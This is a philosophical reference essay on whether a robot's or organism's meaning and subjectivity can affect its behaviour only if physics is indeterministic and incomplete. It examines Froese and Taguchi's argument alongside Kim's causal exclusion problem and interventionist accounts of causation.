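# Indeterminism, Physical Incompleteness and Subjectivity in Artificial Systems

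## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could have a mind, and whether that mind would affect what the machine does. One line of argument in recent cognitive science holds that meaning or experience can influence a system's behaviour only if the physical world does not fully determine that behaviour. When a robot's battery runs low, for example, a sensor registers the drop in voltage, a program compares the reading with a threshold, and the motors drive the robot to its charger. An engineer with the circuit diagram and the code can explain every movement. The charger might also mean something to the robot, so that reaching it is worthwhile from the robot's own point of view. But the engineer's explanation was already complete without that meaning, and a robot to which nothing mattered would seem to take the same path.

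In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019), the cognitive scientist Tom Froese and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi argue that in a deterministic world the charger's meaning would have no effect on what happens. A few terms need definitions before anyone can judge this argument, because several of them sound interchangeable but mean different things.

### How things come to matter to a system

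AI researchers first met the puzzle as a problem about symbols. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could belong to the system itself, when it seems to belong to the people who read the output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook, and passes out answers that satisfy the Chinese speakers outside. The man doesn't understand the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. In the same paper he rejected the "robot reply", which proposes giving the program a body with a camera and wheels so that it could understand.

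Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, treat such arguments as variations on the design problem of how to build a system so that features of the world are significant from the system's own perspective, and not only from a designer's or observer's. A referee of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* complained about grouping the arguments in this way, since Harnad's problem concerns the interpretation of symbols and Searle's concerns understanding. The complaint is fair, but the charger case needs only what the arguments share. If the robot's program contains the line "seek the charger below 20 per cent", the threshold matters to the engineer who chose it, but nothing so far shows that it matters to the robot. The statistical correlation between the sensor reading and the battery level does not show this either, since a thermometer's reading is correlated with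 temperature in the same way.

To explain how things can matter to a system, Froese and Ziemke turn to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Roughly, this approach holds that things matter to living beings because living beings must keep themselves going. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), by Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Froese, spells this out with two properties, autonomy and adaptivity. A system has autonomy when its processes form a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other, so that the whole continually rebuilds itself and would fall apart if the rebuilding stopped. It has adaptivity when it can detect that it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before it gets there. A bacterium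 that swims towards compounds it can metabolise, and away from substances that block its metabolism, has both. The food is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone observes it. In *Life is precious because it is precarious* (2017), Froese argues that a living individual expresses a value inherent in its way of life when it actively adapts although it might passively disintegrate, and that this is the source of all more refined norms.

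The charger robot does badly by this standard. If its battery runs flat, its chassis, chips and program stay intact, and somebody can recharge it later. A bacterium that stops feeding decays. Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce and maintain themselves, so some have tried the easier task of building robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves as habits do. On the enactive view, such a robot might acquire its own norms without a metabolism. *The Problem of Meaning* treats the project as promising but unfinished.

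All of this concerns how meaning arises, and even a complete account of that might not explain how meaning, once present, could affect behaviour. Even if sugar has significance for the bacterium, a biochemist can still explain its swimming by receptors, signalling proteins and the rotation of the flagella, just as the engineer explained the robot by its circuits. Froese and Taguchi accept much of the enactive account of where meaning comes from, then ask how meaning "as such", by which they mean meaning on its own terms, could make a difference to what happens. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the same distinction about consciousness, contrasting the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's conditions under which a system could be conscious at all with Froese's question of how consciousness could have causal effects in a system that has it. The argument from indeterminism is about how meaning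 affects behaviour, so someone who doubts that any present robot has a point of view can still ask whether a robot that had one could act on it.

*Meaning* is the significance a situation has for the system itself. *Subjectivity* is having a point of view from which things matter or are experienced. Meaning or subjectivity *makes a difference* when behaviour depends on it as such. Froese and Taguchi worry about "mental impotence", the possibility that a point of view adds nothing to what objective processes already bring about. So for them, an influence that physical causes fully account for would not be an influence. Other philosophers require less for something to make a difference, and much of the later dispute depends on who is right.

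### The physical vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (Carl Hoefer) defines a world as deterministic if and only if the way things are at a time t fixes, as a matter of natural law, the way things go thereafter. The *full physical state*, S(t), is everything physical about a system and its surroundings at time t. Under determinism, S(t₀) and the laws allow exactly one S(t) for each later t. Under indeterminism, the same S(t₀) and laws allow more than one.

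The word "full" matters because no list of past events in a Newtonian universe, however long, fixes a later event by itself, as Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Adding one more massive body would change the forces, so the list fixes the future only on the further condition that nothing else exists. This matters for robots because calling one deterministic usually means only that the chip's state and inputs fix its next state. Those inputs come from outside, so a child's foot can send the robot off course without violating determinism. The full state has to include the robot's surroundings, and the foot is part of them.

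Indeterminism does not yet mean that physics has run out of things to say. Take a radium atom as standard quantum mechanics describes it. The fullest physical description does not determine when the atom will decay, but it does give the probability of decay within any stretch of time, 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a constant for the isotope. The outcome is open and the chance is fixed. *Physical incompleteness* is a stronger condition: the physical facts and laws do not settle everything about what happens, not even the probabilities. (It has no connection with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It also differs from Einstein's complaint that quantum mechanics leaves something out, since the hidden variables that might cure that defect would be further physical facts.)

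The philosopher John Norton thinks Newton's laws can fail to supply even a probability for what happens next. He describes a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever or to begin sliding at any moment and in any direction, and nothing in them makes one moment or direction more likely than another. Other philosophers have questioned whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system, but it is an especially good illustration of incompleteness, partly because it doesn't involve a mind.

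Incompleteness is also possible in a world whose course as a whole is fixed, provided that something non-physical does the rest of the fixing. Hoefer's entry mentions Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, on which everything has a reason for being so and not otherwise. God's willing things to be just so would satisfy the principle, with no help from physical law. For a case nearer to hand, imagine that physics allows the robot to go left or right and gives no odds, and that a strict psychological law, not itself part of physics, sends it towards whatever it values most. The two distinctions therefore cross:

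| | Physically complete: physical facts and laws fix the outcome or its chances | Physically incomplete: physical facts and laws leave even the chances unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **All facts together, physical or not, allow one future** | A Newtonian billiard table with no friction and no outside influence | Physics lets the robot go left or right and gives no odds; a strict non-physical law picks the side |
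| **All facts together allow more than one future** | A radium atom in standard quantum mechanics | Norton's ball on the dome, with nothing further to decide when it slides |

The rows concern the world's overall course, given all the facts and not just the physical ones. The robot under the strict psychological law has a fixed overall course, but it is still indeterministic in the physical sense defined above, because its physical state and the physical laws alone permit two sequels. Whenever physics leaves even the chances of a movement unsettled, physical indeterminism follows. But physics can still fix the chances of a physically undetermined event, as it does for the radium atom. People who hope to make room for the mind by wiring a quantum device into a machine tend to overlook this. The device would give the machine open outcomes, but standard quantum mechanics would still fix their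 chances.

Froese uses similar words slightly differently. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* lists the axioms of his irruption theory. In that list, "incomplete materiality" means that nobody can measure how motivations, as such, make a difference to the material basis of behaviour. The axiom relevant to incompleteness in the sense used here is "underdetermined materiality", the axiom that the material basis does not fix behaviour.

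*Causal closure* is the thesis that every physical effect has sufficient physical causes or, for chance events, physically fixed chances. The decay of radium is consistent with causal closure. The ball on the dome violates it even though nothing non-physical pushes the ball, so a gap in the physical causes is no evidence that something else fills it. *Supervenience* is the thesis that there is no difference in mind or meaning without some physical difference. So if two robots and their surroundings are physically identical, the charger means something to both robots or to neither.

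Closure and supervenience are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. Closure holds without supervenience if one of the two identical robots has experiences and its twin has none, while both roll to the charger for the same physical reasons. Supervenience holds without closure if a point of view always comes with a certain arrangement of matter, and that point of view then moves the robot off the path that physical causes alone would have produced. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), the physicist Hans Briegel raises a possibility of this second kind when he asks whether the laws of physics might be incomplete, with new laws to be found at the level of complex living things. His own model of a free artificial agent does not use such laws and stays within a well-defined physical scheme.

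The enactive account in *The Problem of Meaning* makes meaning depend on an organism's history as well as its present structure. Two robots might then be identical atom for atom today, yet the charger could mean different things to them because they have different pasts. This would not make meaning non-physical, since their pasts differ physically. But an enactivist who accepts supervenience may have to allow the physical difference to lie in the past.

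### Hard cases

Chaos causes the most confusion, because people readily equate determinism with predictability. Ismael distinguishes the two with the example of a box that has a red light and a green light. The box takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other. Any programmer could make one, and it doesn't require indeterminism. Yet no predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the box can correctly predict which light will flash.

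Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small differences in their starting conditions grow. Hoefer's example is the frictionless billiard table, now with a rounded obstacle on it. If two shots start almost identically, each bounce off the curved surface widens the difference between them, and after several bounces their paths are unrelated. The laws still allow only one path for each exact starting point. The ball's motion can look random or orderly depending on how finely we record it. A record of which quarter of the table the ball occupies every 30 seconds seems patternless, but recording its position in two-centimetre squares every tenth of a second reveals the order. A robot with chaotic circuitry is likewise deterministic, as is a program that computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, even if their behaviour surprises everyone.

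The philosopher Patrick Suppes, drawing on theorems by Donald Ornstein, argued that some processes fit a deterministic model and an indeterministic one equally well, no matter how many observations anyone makes. Hoefer is more cautious, noting that a finer or different view of the same system may reveal that it is deterministic, and that others dispute Suppes's conclusion. Even on Hoefer's view, erratic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a system's future was open.

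Quantum mechanics is a less secure example of indeterminism than it looks, as the physicist David Bohm showed in 1952. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position and velocity at all times. The wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system, evolves by the Schrödinger equation. A second equation, the guidance equation, uses the wavefunction and the particles' starting positions to determine how they move. If the starting conditions have the right statistical spread, the theory predicts exactly the same experimental results as textbook quantum mechanics. On this account, the starting conditions determined when the radium atom would decay, and the probabilities measure our ignorance of where its particles began. The atom therefore moves up a row in the table, although the predicted measurements are unchanged.

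The philosopher David Wallace has argued that Bohm's theory does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories of the Standard Model, the basis of modern particle physics. John Bell proposed a way to extend it to such theories, but his version is not deterministic. Interpretations in which the wavefunction never collapses, such as the many-worlds interpretation, are also deterministic, because the wavefunction always follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic.

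Whether classical physics is deterministic is also disputed. Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without determinism*, argue that Newtonian mechanics looks deterministic only because physicists tacitly assume a "principle of infinite precision", according to which every physical quantity has an actual value with infinitely many digits, all already determined. They think this assumption is unwarranted because a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, while a real number with endless arbitrary digits would contain an infinite amount. They propose keeping the equations of motion but replacing real numbers with "finite information quantities". The starting position of a billiard ball would then be determined to some number of digits and indeterminate beyond that. The missing digits hardly matter in a pendulum, but on the table with the rounded obstacle they eventually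 determine where the ball goes. Since those digits had no value at the start, more than one path was open.

Restricting physical quantities to rational values would remove the infinite density of information but preserve determinism, because every digit of a fraction such as 1/3 is fixed in advance. It would also make a perfect square with sides of length one physically impossible, because its diagonal is √2, which is irrational. Del Santo and Gisin intend their proposal as an interpretation that no experiment could distinguish from ordinary classical mechanics. They add that even Bohmian mechanics would be indeterministic if its initial conditions lacked full precision.

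Whether Del Santo and Gisin's version of classical physics is also incomplete depends on what makes an indeterminate digit take a value. They leave this open, comparing it to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics and suggesting "top-down causation" as one possible solution. *Anti-Reductionist Philosophy of Science Against Mechanism* (2025), an essay published in instalments by Against Professional Philosophy, goes further and presents Gisin's work as a case against the causal closure of physics. Indeterminism alone is not enough to establish that, because physics is still causally closed if the physical state fixes the chances of each digit.

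Physics has not settled whether nature is deterministic, and it may never do so. Hoefer surveys the major theories and concludes that we can learn nothing certain about our world from them, because all of them are too flawed to be the final theory. Even a final theory with chancy laws might have a deterministic rival that fits the same data, as standard quantum mechanics already does. Del Santo and Gisin agree that science can neither confirm nor refute indeterminism. They discuss Bell tests, experiments on pairs of entangled particles, which can certify that results are genuinely random only if the choice of what to measure was independent of the particles' state. A little initial indeterminacy can yield much more, but the experiment cannot prove that the initial indeterminacy was there. An argument that needs real indeterminism in a robot therefore relies on a premise about the world that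 no test of the robot could establish.

However, the philosopher Christian List thinks the openness can come from somewhere other than physics. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he argues that determinism is relative to a level of description, so the same world may be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. Suppose a robot has four possible full physical states, a, b, c and d, and the laws always take a to c and b to d. States a and b differ only in the last digit of a voltage reading. In c the robot has turned towards the charger, and in d it has carried on towards the door. Anyone who describes the robot in ordinary terms will count both a and b as "low battery, middle of the room", and at that level the same state has two possible sequels.

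Rodgers (2015), in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise*, illustrates List's point with a person eating a cheese sandwich. The person's state, described as the state of an agent, is compatible both with finishing the sandwich and with putting it down to open a packet of oatcakes, even if the underlying physics permits only one of these. Like List, many recent authors place free will and determinism on different levels, as Menges (2021) notes in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*.

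By the definitions above, though, List's robot is deterministic, because its full physical state fixed what it would do. The second possibility appears only when a description leaves out the digit that distinguishes a from b. List would not see this as a defect, because he holds that the human and social sciences, not fundamental physics, are the right place to ask what an agent can do. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies this view to machines, arguing that nobody should expect the underlying algorithms to be indeterministic and that the question is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent that chooses between alternatives. A reader of Rodgers's summary objected that this still leaves mental causation unexplained. The objection holds if making a difference has to mean adding something to what physical causes settle, since the voltage reading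 settled everything the robot did. If it is enough that the robot's goals explain its behaviour at their own level, a deterministic robot could qualify, and the charger's meaning could matter even if physical causes settle everything the robot does.

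## The argument that a deterministic system leaves meaning nothing to do

Written out in steps, the argument that Froese and Taguchi make from meaning to physics is short:

1. Meaning, as such, makes a difference to behaviour.
2. To make a difference as such, meaning has to add something to what objective processes already bring about.
3. If nature is deterministic and complete, earlier physical states and the laws settle everything an agent will do, so there is nothing to add.
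4. Therefore nature, at least at the scale of living bodies, is not both deterministic and complete.

This conclusion follows from the premises, but Froese and Taguchi argue for a stronger one, that nature is both nondeterministic and incomplete. For that they also need the premise that meaning would still make no difference if physics fixed only the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

Most of the support for the first premise comes from ordinary experience. In *Irruption and Absorption*, Froese describes stretching his arms because he wanted to relieve the tension in his back. If the desire made a difference in its own right, he reasons, then the bodily changes did not follow completely from earlier observable material causes, even in principle. He infers this from the desire's effect rather than from quantum theory, though he compares his claim with John Conway and Simon Kochen's strong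 free will theorem, which concerns the behaviour of particles.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami add in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that it is awkward to deny that ends affect behaviour, because scientists pursue ends when they develop theories, including the theory that ends have no effect.

These considerations support the first premise better than the second. When I reach for a cup because I want tea, I can tell from experience that the wanting matters to the reaching, but not whether it contributes anything beyond what my brain and muscles do. The second premise expresses the worry about "mental impotence" that Froese and Taguchi raise. They use the cup example themselves, in a passage that draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas. They say it only recognises that an intention could move an arm in principle, without explaining how.

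Froese and Taguchi also make a more ambitious objection to determinism. On the enactive view, an organism has a point of view because it keeps itself in existence despite the risk of falling apart, which Jonas called "needful freedom". Froese and Taguchi ask why, if all the organism's processes were fixed in advance, we should say that it keeps itself going when we could equally say that its continuation merely happens to it. This would make determinism a threat to the existence of meaning as well as to its effects. But the definitions of autonomy and adaptivity do not mention determinism, and a bacterium satisfies them whether or not its chemistry could have gone otherwise. The stronger conclusion follows only if one already believes that a determined process cannot be something the organism does.

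### Three ways to fit meaning into nature

Froese and Taguchi sort attempts to give meaning a place in nature into three strategies, named in the style of programming notation. *Nature++* adds an extra element. Representational theories of mind do this by putting an internal representation between the system and its environment. A designer following this strategy might give the charger robot a stored symbol for "charger, good". But the symbol affects the motors through the voltages that encode it, and the same voltages would drive the motors in the same way if the symbol stood for something else or for nothing.

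*Nature==* identifies mind with the dynamics of brain, body and world. Most enactive theories take this view. It needs no inner symbol, but Froese and Taguchi think it too leaves meaning with no effect. If the charger's significance is simply a pattern in the robot's sensing and moving, then the pattern produces the robot's behavior, and a physicist can describe the pattern without mentioning significance.

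In their own subtractive strategy, *nature--*, they propose that physical determination is weaker in living things than in ordinary macroscopic objects, and that this relative lack is how subjectivity appears to an observer who can measure only objective things. They infer, among other things, that nobody could know a living being completely in objective terms until it was dead.

In their replies to the referees, Froese and Taguchi describe the project as more methodological than metaphysical, and suggest that the formalisms of quantum physics might suit living things because physicists designed them for phenomena that don't behave like macroscopic objects. Psychologists who work on "quantum cognition" already use quantum probability to model human judgements, usually without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. Such a model could fit the behaviour of a deterministic brain, so it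 would not be evidence of physical indeterminism. The argument needs a metaphysical claim as well as a method, and Froese and Taguchi make one elsewhere in the replies when they say that the limit on prediction does not come from measurement problems or a lack of knowledge.

Froese and Taguchi also connect the proposal with psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings have not recurred when other researchers repeated the experiments. Psychologists describe behaviour with probabilities, and if Froese and Taguchi are right, even an idealised future science could not eliminate all uncertainty. However, irreducible uncertainty about individuals would not by itself make findings fail to replicate. Nobody can predict when a given radium atom will decay, but every laboratory measures the same half-life for radium. The uncertainty would cause replication failures only if the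 probabilities shifted from one study to the next, and small samples and selective publication can also cause them.

### The two-slit test

When a referee asked for an example, Froese and Taguchi added a prediction. In the two-slit experiment of quantum physics, particles pass through a barrier with two openings, and nobody can predict where a given particle will land on the screen behind it. Froese and Taguchi imagine a version in which a living being must pass through one of two identical slits. They predict that no one could forecast the outcome of each trial, however simple the organism and however much we know about the situation. Researchers could then study the processes that produce the uncertainty.

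The prediction can be tested. If someone learned to forecast every choice a simple worm makes from a sufficiently detailed record of its body and surroundings, this would count heavily against the nature-- strategy. Failed forecasts would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because a deterministic worm with chaotic nerves would also be unpredictable to anyone whose measurements were slightly inexact. Even if the worm's choice depended on a quantum event, that event could still be determined, as in Bohm's theory.

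Another weakness of the design is that the slits are identical. Going left therefore means the same to the worm as going right, so meaning gives it no reason to prefer either one. The test might reveal randomness in worms, but to find out whether meaning was responsible, an experimenter would have to vary what the options meant to the worm while keeping its physical state the same. It is not obvious that anyone could do this, even in principle.

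### What the referees made of it

The journal published the referees' reports and the replies. The first referee agreed that a nondeterministic nature is a necessary step, but said it does not explain how reasons and norms could act as causes. The referee also objected to Froese and Taguchi's description of adding nondeterminism and incompleteness as a small conceptual step. The referee thought it revolutionary, partly because it would imply that time is real, and recommended the physicist Lee Smolin's work on the subject. Froese and Taguchi added a footnote explaining that the step is small for scientists used to unpredictable complex systems, but granting that it has profound implications for our understanding of reality.

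The second referee recommended publication but found the main argument "not very strong". One of this referee's counterexamples is an artificial agent whose decisions come from quantum models, and so are not determined, but which still does not grasp the meaning of what it does. Froese and Taguchi agreed that this agent shows indeterminacy is not sufficient for meaning, and they left the sufficient conditions to future research. This is a major concession for anyone hoping to build a machine with a point of view. On Froese and Taguchi's own account, adding a quantum random number generator to the charger robot would remove one obstacle but would not show that anything mattered to the robot.

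The referee also doubted that indeterminism is necessary, and imagined an agent that can't avoid acting as it does but knows why it acts that way. Froese and Taguchi answered that if an agent can't avoid a bodily movement, the movement isn't an action. They compared such a movement to a swimmer being carried about by waves. The swimmer may understand why she is drifting, but her understanding doesn't affect where she goes. If all movements were like that, they said, meaning could make no difference to movement.

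I doubt this answers the referee. Drifting on a wave clearly differs from swimming ashore for lunch, even in a deterministic world. The swimmer would have stayed in the water if she hadn't been hungry, whereas the wave would have carried her the same way whatever she wanted. Froese and Taguchi would say that the hunger's physical basis accounts for all of this, so her wanting lunch "as such" still did nothing. But then their argument rests on the premise that a real difference has to go beyond the objective, and the wave example gives that premise no further support.

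The same referee asked how openness in nature at large, which does not come from the agent, could amount to the agent's own freedom. Froese and Taguchi called the question highly important but beyond the scope of the paper, which concerned only a necessary condition for freedom. The familiar objection that chance is not control starts from the same gap between openness in nature and the agent's own freedom.

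### A reconstruction in terms of information

Information theory lets us state exactly how much indeterminism the argument needs. The following reconstruction is this reference's own, not Froese and Taguchi's. Let S be the full physical state at some moment, M the meaning the situation has for the system at that moment, and B what the system does next, classified into a finite list of possible behaviours. Suppose S, M and B vary across many occasions.

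The first quantity is H(B|S), the *conditional entropy* of B given S. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the behaviour remains on average for someone who knows the full physical state. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The second quantity is I(M;B|S), the *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much of that remaining uncertainty would disappear, on average, if the person also learned the meaning. Nobody can remove more uncertainty than there is, so

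I(M;B|S) ≤ H(B|S).

By definition, I(M;B|S) = H(B|S) − H(B|S,M), where the last term is the uncertainty about B that remains once both S and M are known. Under determinism, S and the laws allow only one B, so both entropies are 0 and therefore I(M;B|S) = 0. This result is the third premise of the argument in mathematical form. Someone who knows the full physical state of a deterministic robot learns nothing more about its behaviour from what the charger means to it.

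Conditional mutual information is also symmetrical, so it can equally be written as H(M|S) − H(M|S,B). This gives a second limit:

I(M;B|S) ≤ H(M|S).

Here H(M|S) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the physical state is known. If meaning supervenes on the full physical state, H(M|S) is zero, because the same S always comes with the same M. The left side is then zero again, *even if the state leaves the behaviour completely undetermined*. Suppose that physics gives the robot an even chance of going left or right, so that H(B|S) is one bit. If its physical state also fixes what left and right mean to it, then someone who knows the state already knows the meaning, and the meaning can't help them predict which way the robot will go.

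I(M;B|S) can also be zero when the outcome is open, which explains why Froese and Taguchi ask for incompleteness as well as indeterminism. Suppose that S fixes the chance of each behaviour and no further fact could change it, as standard quantum mechanics does for the radium atom. The probability of B given S and M together is then the same as its probability given S alone, so I(M;B|S) is zero.

On this reading, the argument has to give up supervenience as well as determinism and completeness. Froese and colleagues say that if ends supervene on biological processes in a causally complete physical world, there is no conceptual room for ends as such to have effects. By the second inequality, dropping completeness alone is not enough. Some of what they write suggests that they also deny supervenience, such as their claim that meaning would have to operate "akin to a hidden variable" from the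 point of view of measurement. If S contains everything physical, a variable hidden from S is not physical, and two physically identical robots in identical surroundings could differ in what the charger meant to them.

If an enactivist lets meaning depend on a system's physical past, H(M|S) could be above zero without anything non-physical. But this avoids the problem only if the past can affect present behaviour without leaving a trace in the present physical state. Under the laws of physics as normally understood, last week's events affect the robot today only through the traces they left, all of which S includes.

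Both quantities measure dependence, not causation. I(M;B|S) could be positive even if meaning causes nothing, because something outside physics might influence both meaning and behaviour. It could also be zero even if meaning does cause something. For example, a point of view might always accompany a certain arrangement of matter and make the body behave differently from how it would under the existing physical laws alone. Meaning would then supervene on the physical state, so knowing M would add nothing once S is known, but meaning would still affect behaviour. Some philosophers call this strong emergence. It would let Froese and Taguchi keep supervenience, provided they accept that the influence of meaning would appear in any data as one more regularity connecting physical states with behaviour, which a physicist could add to the laws.

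### Kim's exclusion argument

Long before Froese and Taguchi, philosophers had noticed that physical causes seem to leave no role for mental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* traces how the problem changed. It began as the question of how an immaterial mind could move a body. Once most philosophers had given up immaterial minds, it became a question about properties: how could something mental cause behaviour *qua* mental? Froese and Taguchi set the same requirement with the phrase "as such".

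The best-known version is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents it as four claims that cannot all be true. The first is that mental properties are distinct from physical properties, though physical properties necessitate them. The second is that every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties. The third is that some events have causal explanations in terms of mental properties. The fourth, the exclusion principle, is that a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out a causal explanation in terms of another.

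Froese and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Dwayne Moore, in which a man, Sid, climbs a hill because he wants to. A complex process in Sid's brain also triggers the climb and is sufficient for it. If that process is a complete cause, and Sid's wanting to climb is distinct from it, it is unclear what the wanting contributes. An event can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same moment, but it would be very strange if every human action were like that.

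Each way out gives up one of the four claims, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains:

| Position | What it rejects | What it implies about Sid |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Mental causation | His wanting accompanies the climb and contributes nothing to it |
| Interactionist dualism | Physical completeness | Some physical event in the climb lacks a complete physical cause |
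| Reductionism | The distinctness of the mental | His wanting is the brain process, and causes whatever that process causes |
| Compatibilism | The exclusion principle | His wanting and the brain process both explain the climb and do not compete |

Froese and Taguchi reject completeness, as the interactionist dualist does, though they would resist the label. They aim for a "hybrid" view of nature in which the objective and the subjective coexist and depend on each other. Kim instead kept completeness and concluded that beliefs and desires can be causes only if they reduce to physical states. He thought the felt quality of experience could not be reduced, and so concluded that it has no effects.

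Kim's argument does not depend on determinism. If Sid's brain state fixed only a 70 per cent chance that he would climb, the physical explanation would still be as complete as any explanation of a chance event can be, and his wanting to climb would have no more of a causal role than before. For Kim, then, the completeness of the physical explanation is the threat to mental causes. A philosopher who accepts his reasoning will not think that indeterminism alone gives meaning a causal role.

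Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim's claim that the exclusion problem arises "from the very notion of causal explanation" and so needs no heavy metaphysics. Kim's compatibilist critics reply that the problem arises from one particular notion of causal explanation, and that a better notion removes it.

### Causes as difference-makers

The philosopher James Woodward based his interventionist theory of causation on what experimenters do. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Turning a thermostat's dial causes the room to warm because turning it differently would produce a different temperature. On this account, whether meaning causes behaviour depends on whether the behaviour would change if the meaning were different. The theory doesn't require an open future, so the dial would still be a cause even if the thermostat were perfectly deterministic.

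In a small model of the charger robot, the battery gauge has eight equally likely readings, and the reading is the robot's whole physical state. The robot goes to the charger on the four lowest readings and stays away on the four highest. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the charger matters to the robot on exactly those four low readings. An observer who can't see the gauge has one bit of uncertainty about whether the robot will go. Learning whether the charger matters to the robot removes that bit, so I(M;B) = 1. An observer who knows the reading already knows whether the robot will go, so learning the meaning removes no further uncertainty, and I(M;B|S) = 0.

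Both numbers describe the same deterministic robot. Froese and Taguchi want the second to be above zero, because they ask what meaning adds when the physical facts stay the same. The interventionist thinks this is the wrong comparison. If meaning supervenes on the physical state, no experiment can change the meaning while holding the physical state fixed. We can instead change the meaning by whatever physical means are available and see whether the behaviour changes, which it always does in the model.

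List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, go further by treating a cause as a difference-maker. This sets two tests: the effect must occur if the cause is present, and must not occur if the cause is absent. Suppose the gauge shows the second-lowest reading and the robot sets off. The exact reading passes the first test but probably fails the second, because otherwise the gauge would most likely have shown a neighbouring low reading, and the robot would still have gone. The charger's mattering to the robot also passes the first test, and it passes the second because the robot would have stayed where it was if the charger hadn't mattered.

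So in this case, the higher-level property is the difference-maker and the exact physical state is not. List and Menzies conclude that whether the exclusion principle is true depends on contingent facts about the situation, and that one version of it even supports the independence of higher-level causes. In other cases, the exact physical state would be the difference-maker, rather than what the charger means to the robot. This would be so if the robot went to the charger on only one exact reading and stayed put on the neighbouring readings, even though the charger still mattered to it.

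Stephen Yablo had reached a similar view in 1992 with the idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so "scarlet" is too specific and "red" is the better description of the cause. Red and scarlet do not compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo thought that mental properties are related to their physical bases in roughly this way. In the model of the robot, the exact reading carries three bits of information, but only one of them, whether the charger matters to the robot, affects where it goes.

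*Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) supports the same approach in its treatment of levels, drawing on List's point that an agent-level description can leave several futures open when the physical description doesn't. If S in the first inequality stood for an agent-level state, H(B|S) could be above zero in a deterministic world, though Froese and Taguchi would object that this is only because the agent-level state omits physical detail.

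Some philosophers also object to difference-making accounts because they think a cause has to *produce* its effect, and that counterfactual tests only identify the most useful explanation. On their view, the voltages push the current through the motors, whichever description is the most informative. List and Menzies also have to explain in what sense every physical event has a physical cause if the exact physical state is not the difference-making cause of the robot's movement. They could reply, correctly, that the physical state is still *sufficient* for the movement, but then "sufficient" and "cause" no longer mean the same thing, and Kim's claim of completeness needs restating.

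### Froese's answer, and what each side must accept

In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) discusses a compatibilist proposal by the cognitive neuroscientists Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry. They hold that how we experience things motivates what we do, and they explain this by identifying conscious states with global states of the organism that have causal power. Froese agrees that experience motivates action, but he expects the explanation to fail because, like difference-making accounts, it attributes the effect on behavior to something that isn't meaningful.

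Froese makes this argument against his own school. Evan Thompson and Francisco Varela had compared consciousness to an *order parameter*, a single quantity that summarises how many parts of a system move together, much as the direction of a flock summarises the flight of its birds. Froese argues that it does not matter whether the effects of a conscious moment belong to the order parameter or to the neurons beneath it, because either way they are produced entirely by something that can be described without mentioning motivation. He thinks "downward causation" from the whole to its parts would not help either, because one would still have to explain how the motivation, as such, affects the whole.

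Froese takes an example from artificial life, where researchers have built simulations in which adaptive behaviour emerges from dynamics alone, with no process that monitors whether the system is in danger. He thinks that writing "value" on a diagram of such a model doesn't give value a role in it. Froese and colleagues make the point more generally, using the case of Sid. If organisational constraints on Sid's body are sufficient to get him up the hill, whatever distinguishes an end from a mere constraint makes no difference to his climb. They want a theory on which we could, in principle, use measurements to distinguish behaviour that has an end from behaviour that has none.

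The model of the robot shows that the worry is serious. The charger's mattering to the robot passes List and Menzies's tests, but so does "a reading in the lower half of the gauge". The two properties always occur together, so no difference-making test can separate them. The tests would also give the same result for a robot to which nothing mattered. Interventionism can show that the charger's mattering is a cause *if* the low readings amount to its mattering, but not that they do. The compatibilist therefore still needs a theory of what makes a physical condition meaningful, such as the enactive account of self-maintenance.

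Suppose the compatibilist identifies a bacterium's need for sugar with a certain organised condition of its body. Froese will still say that the physical condition is the real cause, but I think this argument proves too much. The temperature of a gas is a matter of the average energy of its molecules, and nobody concludes that temperature never causes anything. If the need just is the condition, it causes whatever the condition causes. Froese and colleagues reply that a theory which identifies the role of ends with a physiological cause is one step away from eliminating ends altogether, because ends have conditions of success and failure. Froese contrasts an animal that cannot find water, which has failed at something, with a river that runs dry, which has not. He thinks a purely physical cause would leave out this difference. Temperature has no conditions of success and failure, so the analogy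 may break down at the point in dispute.

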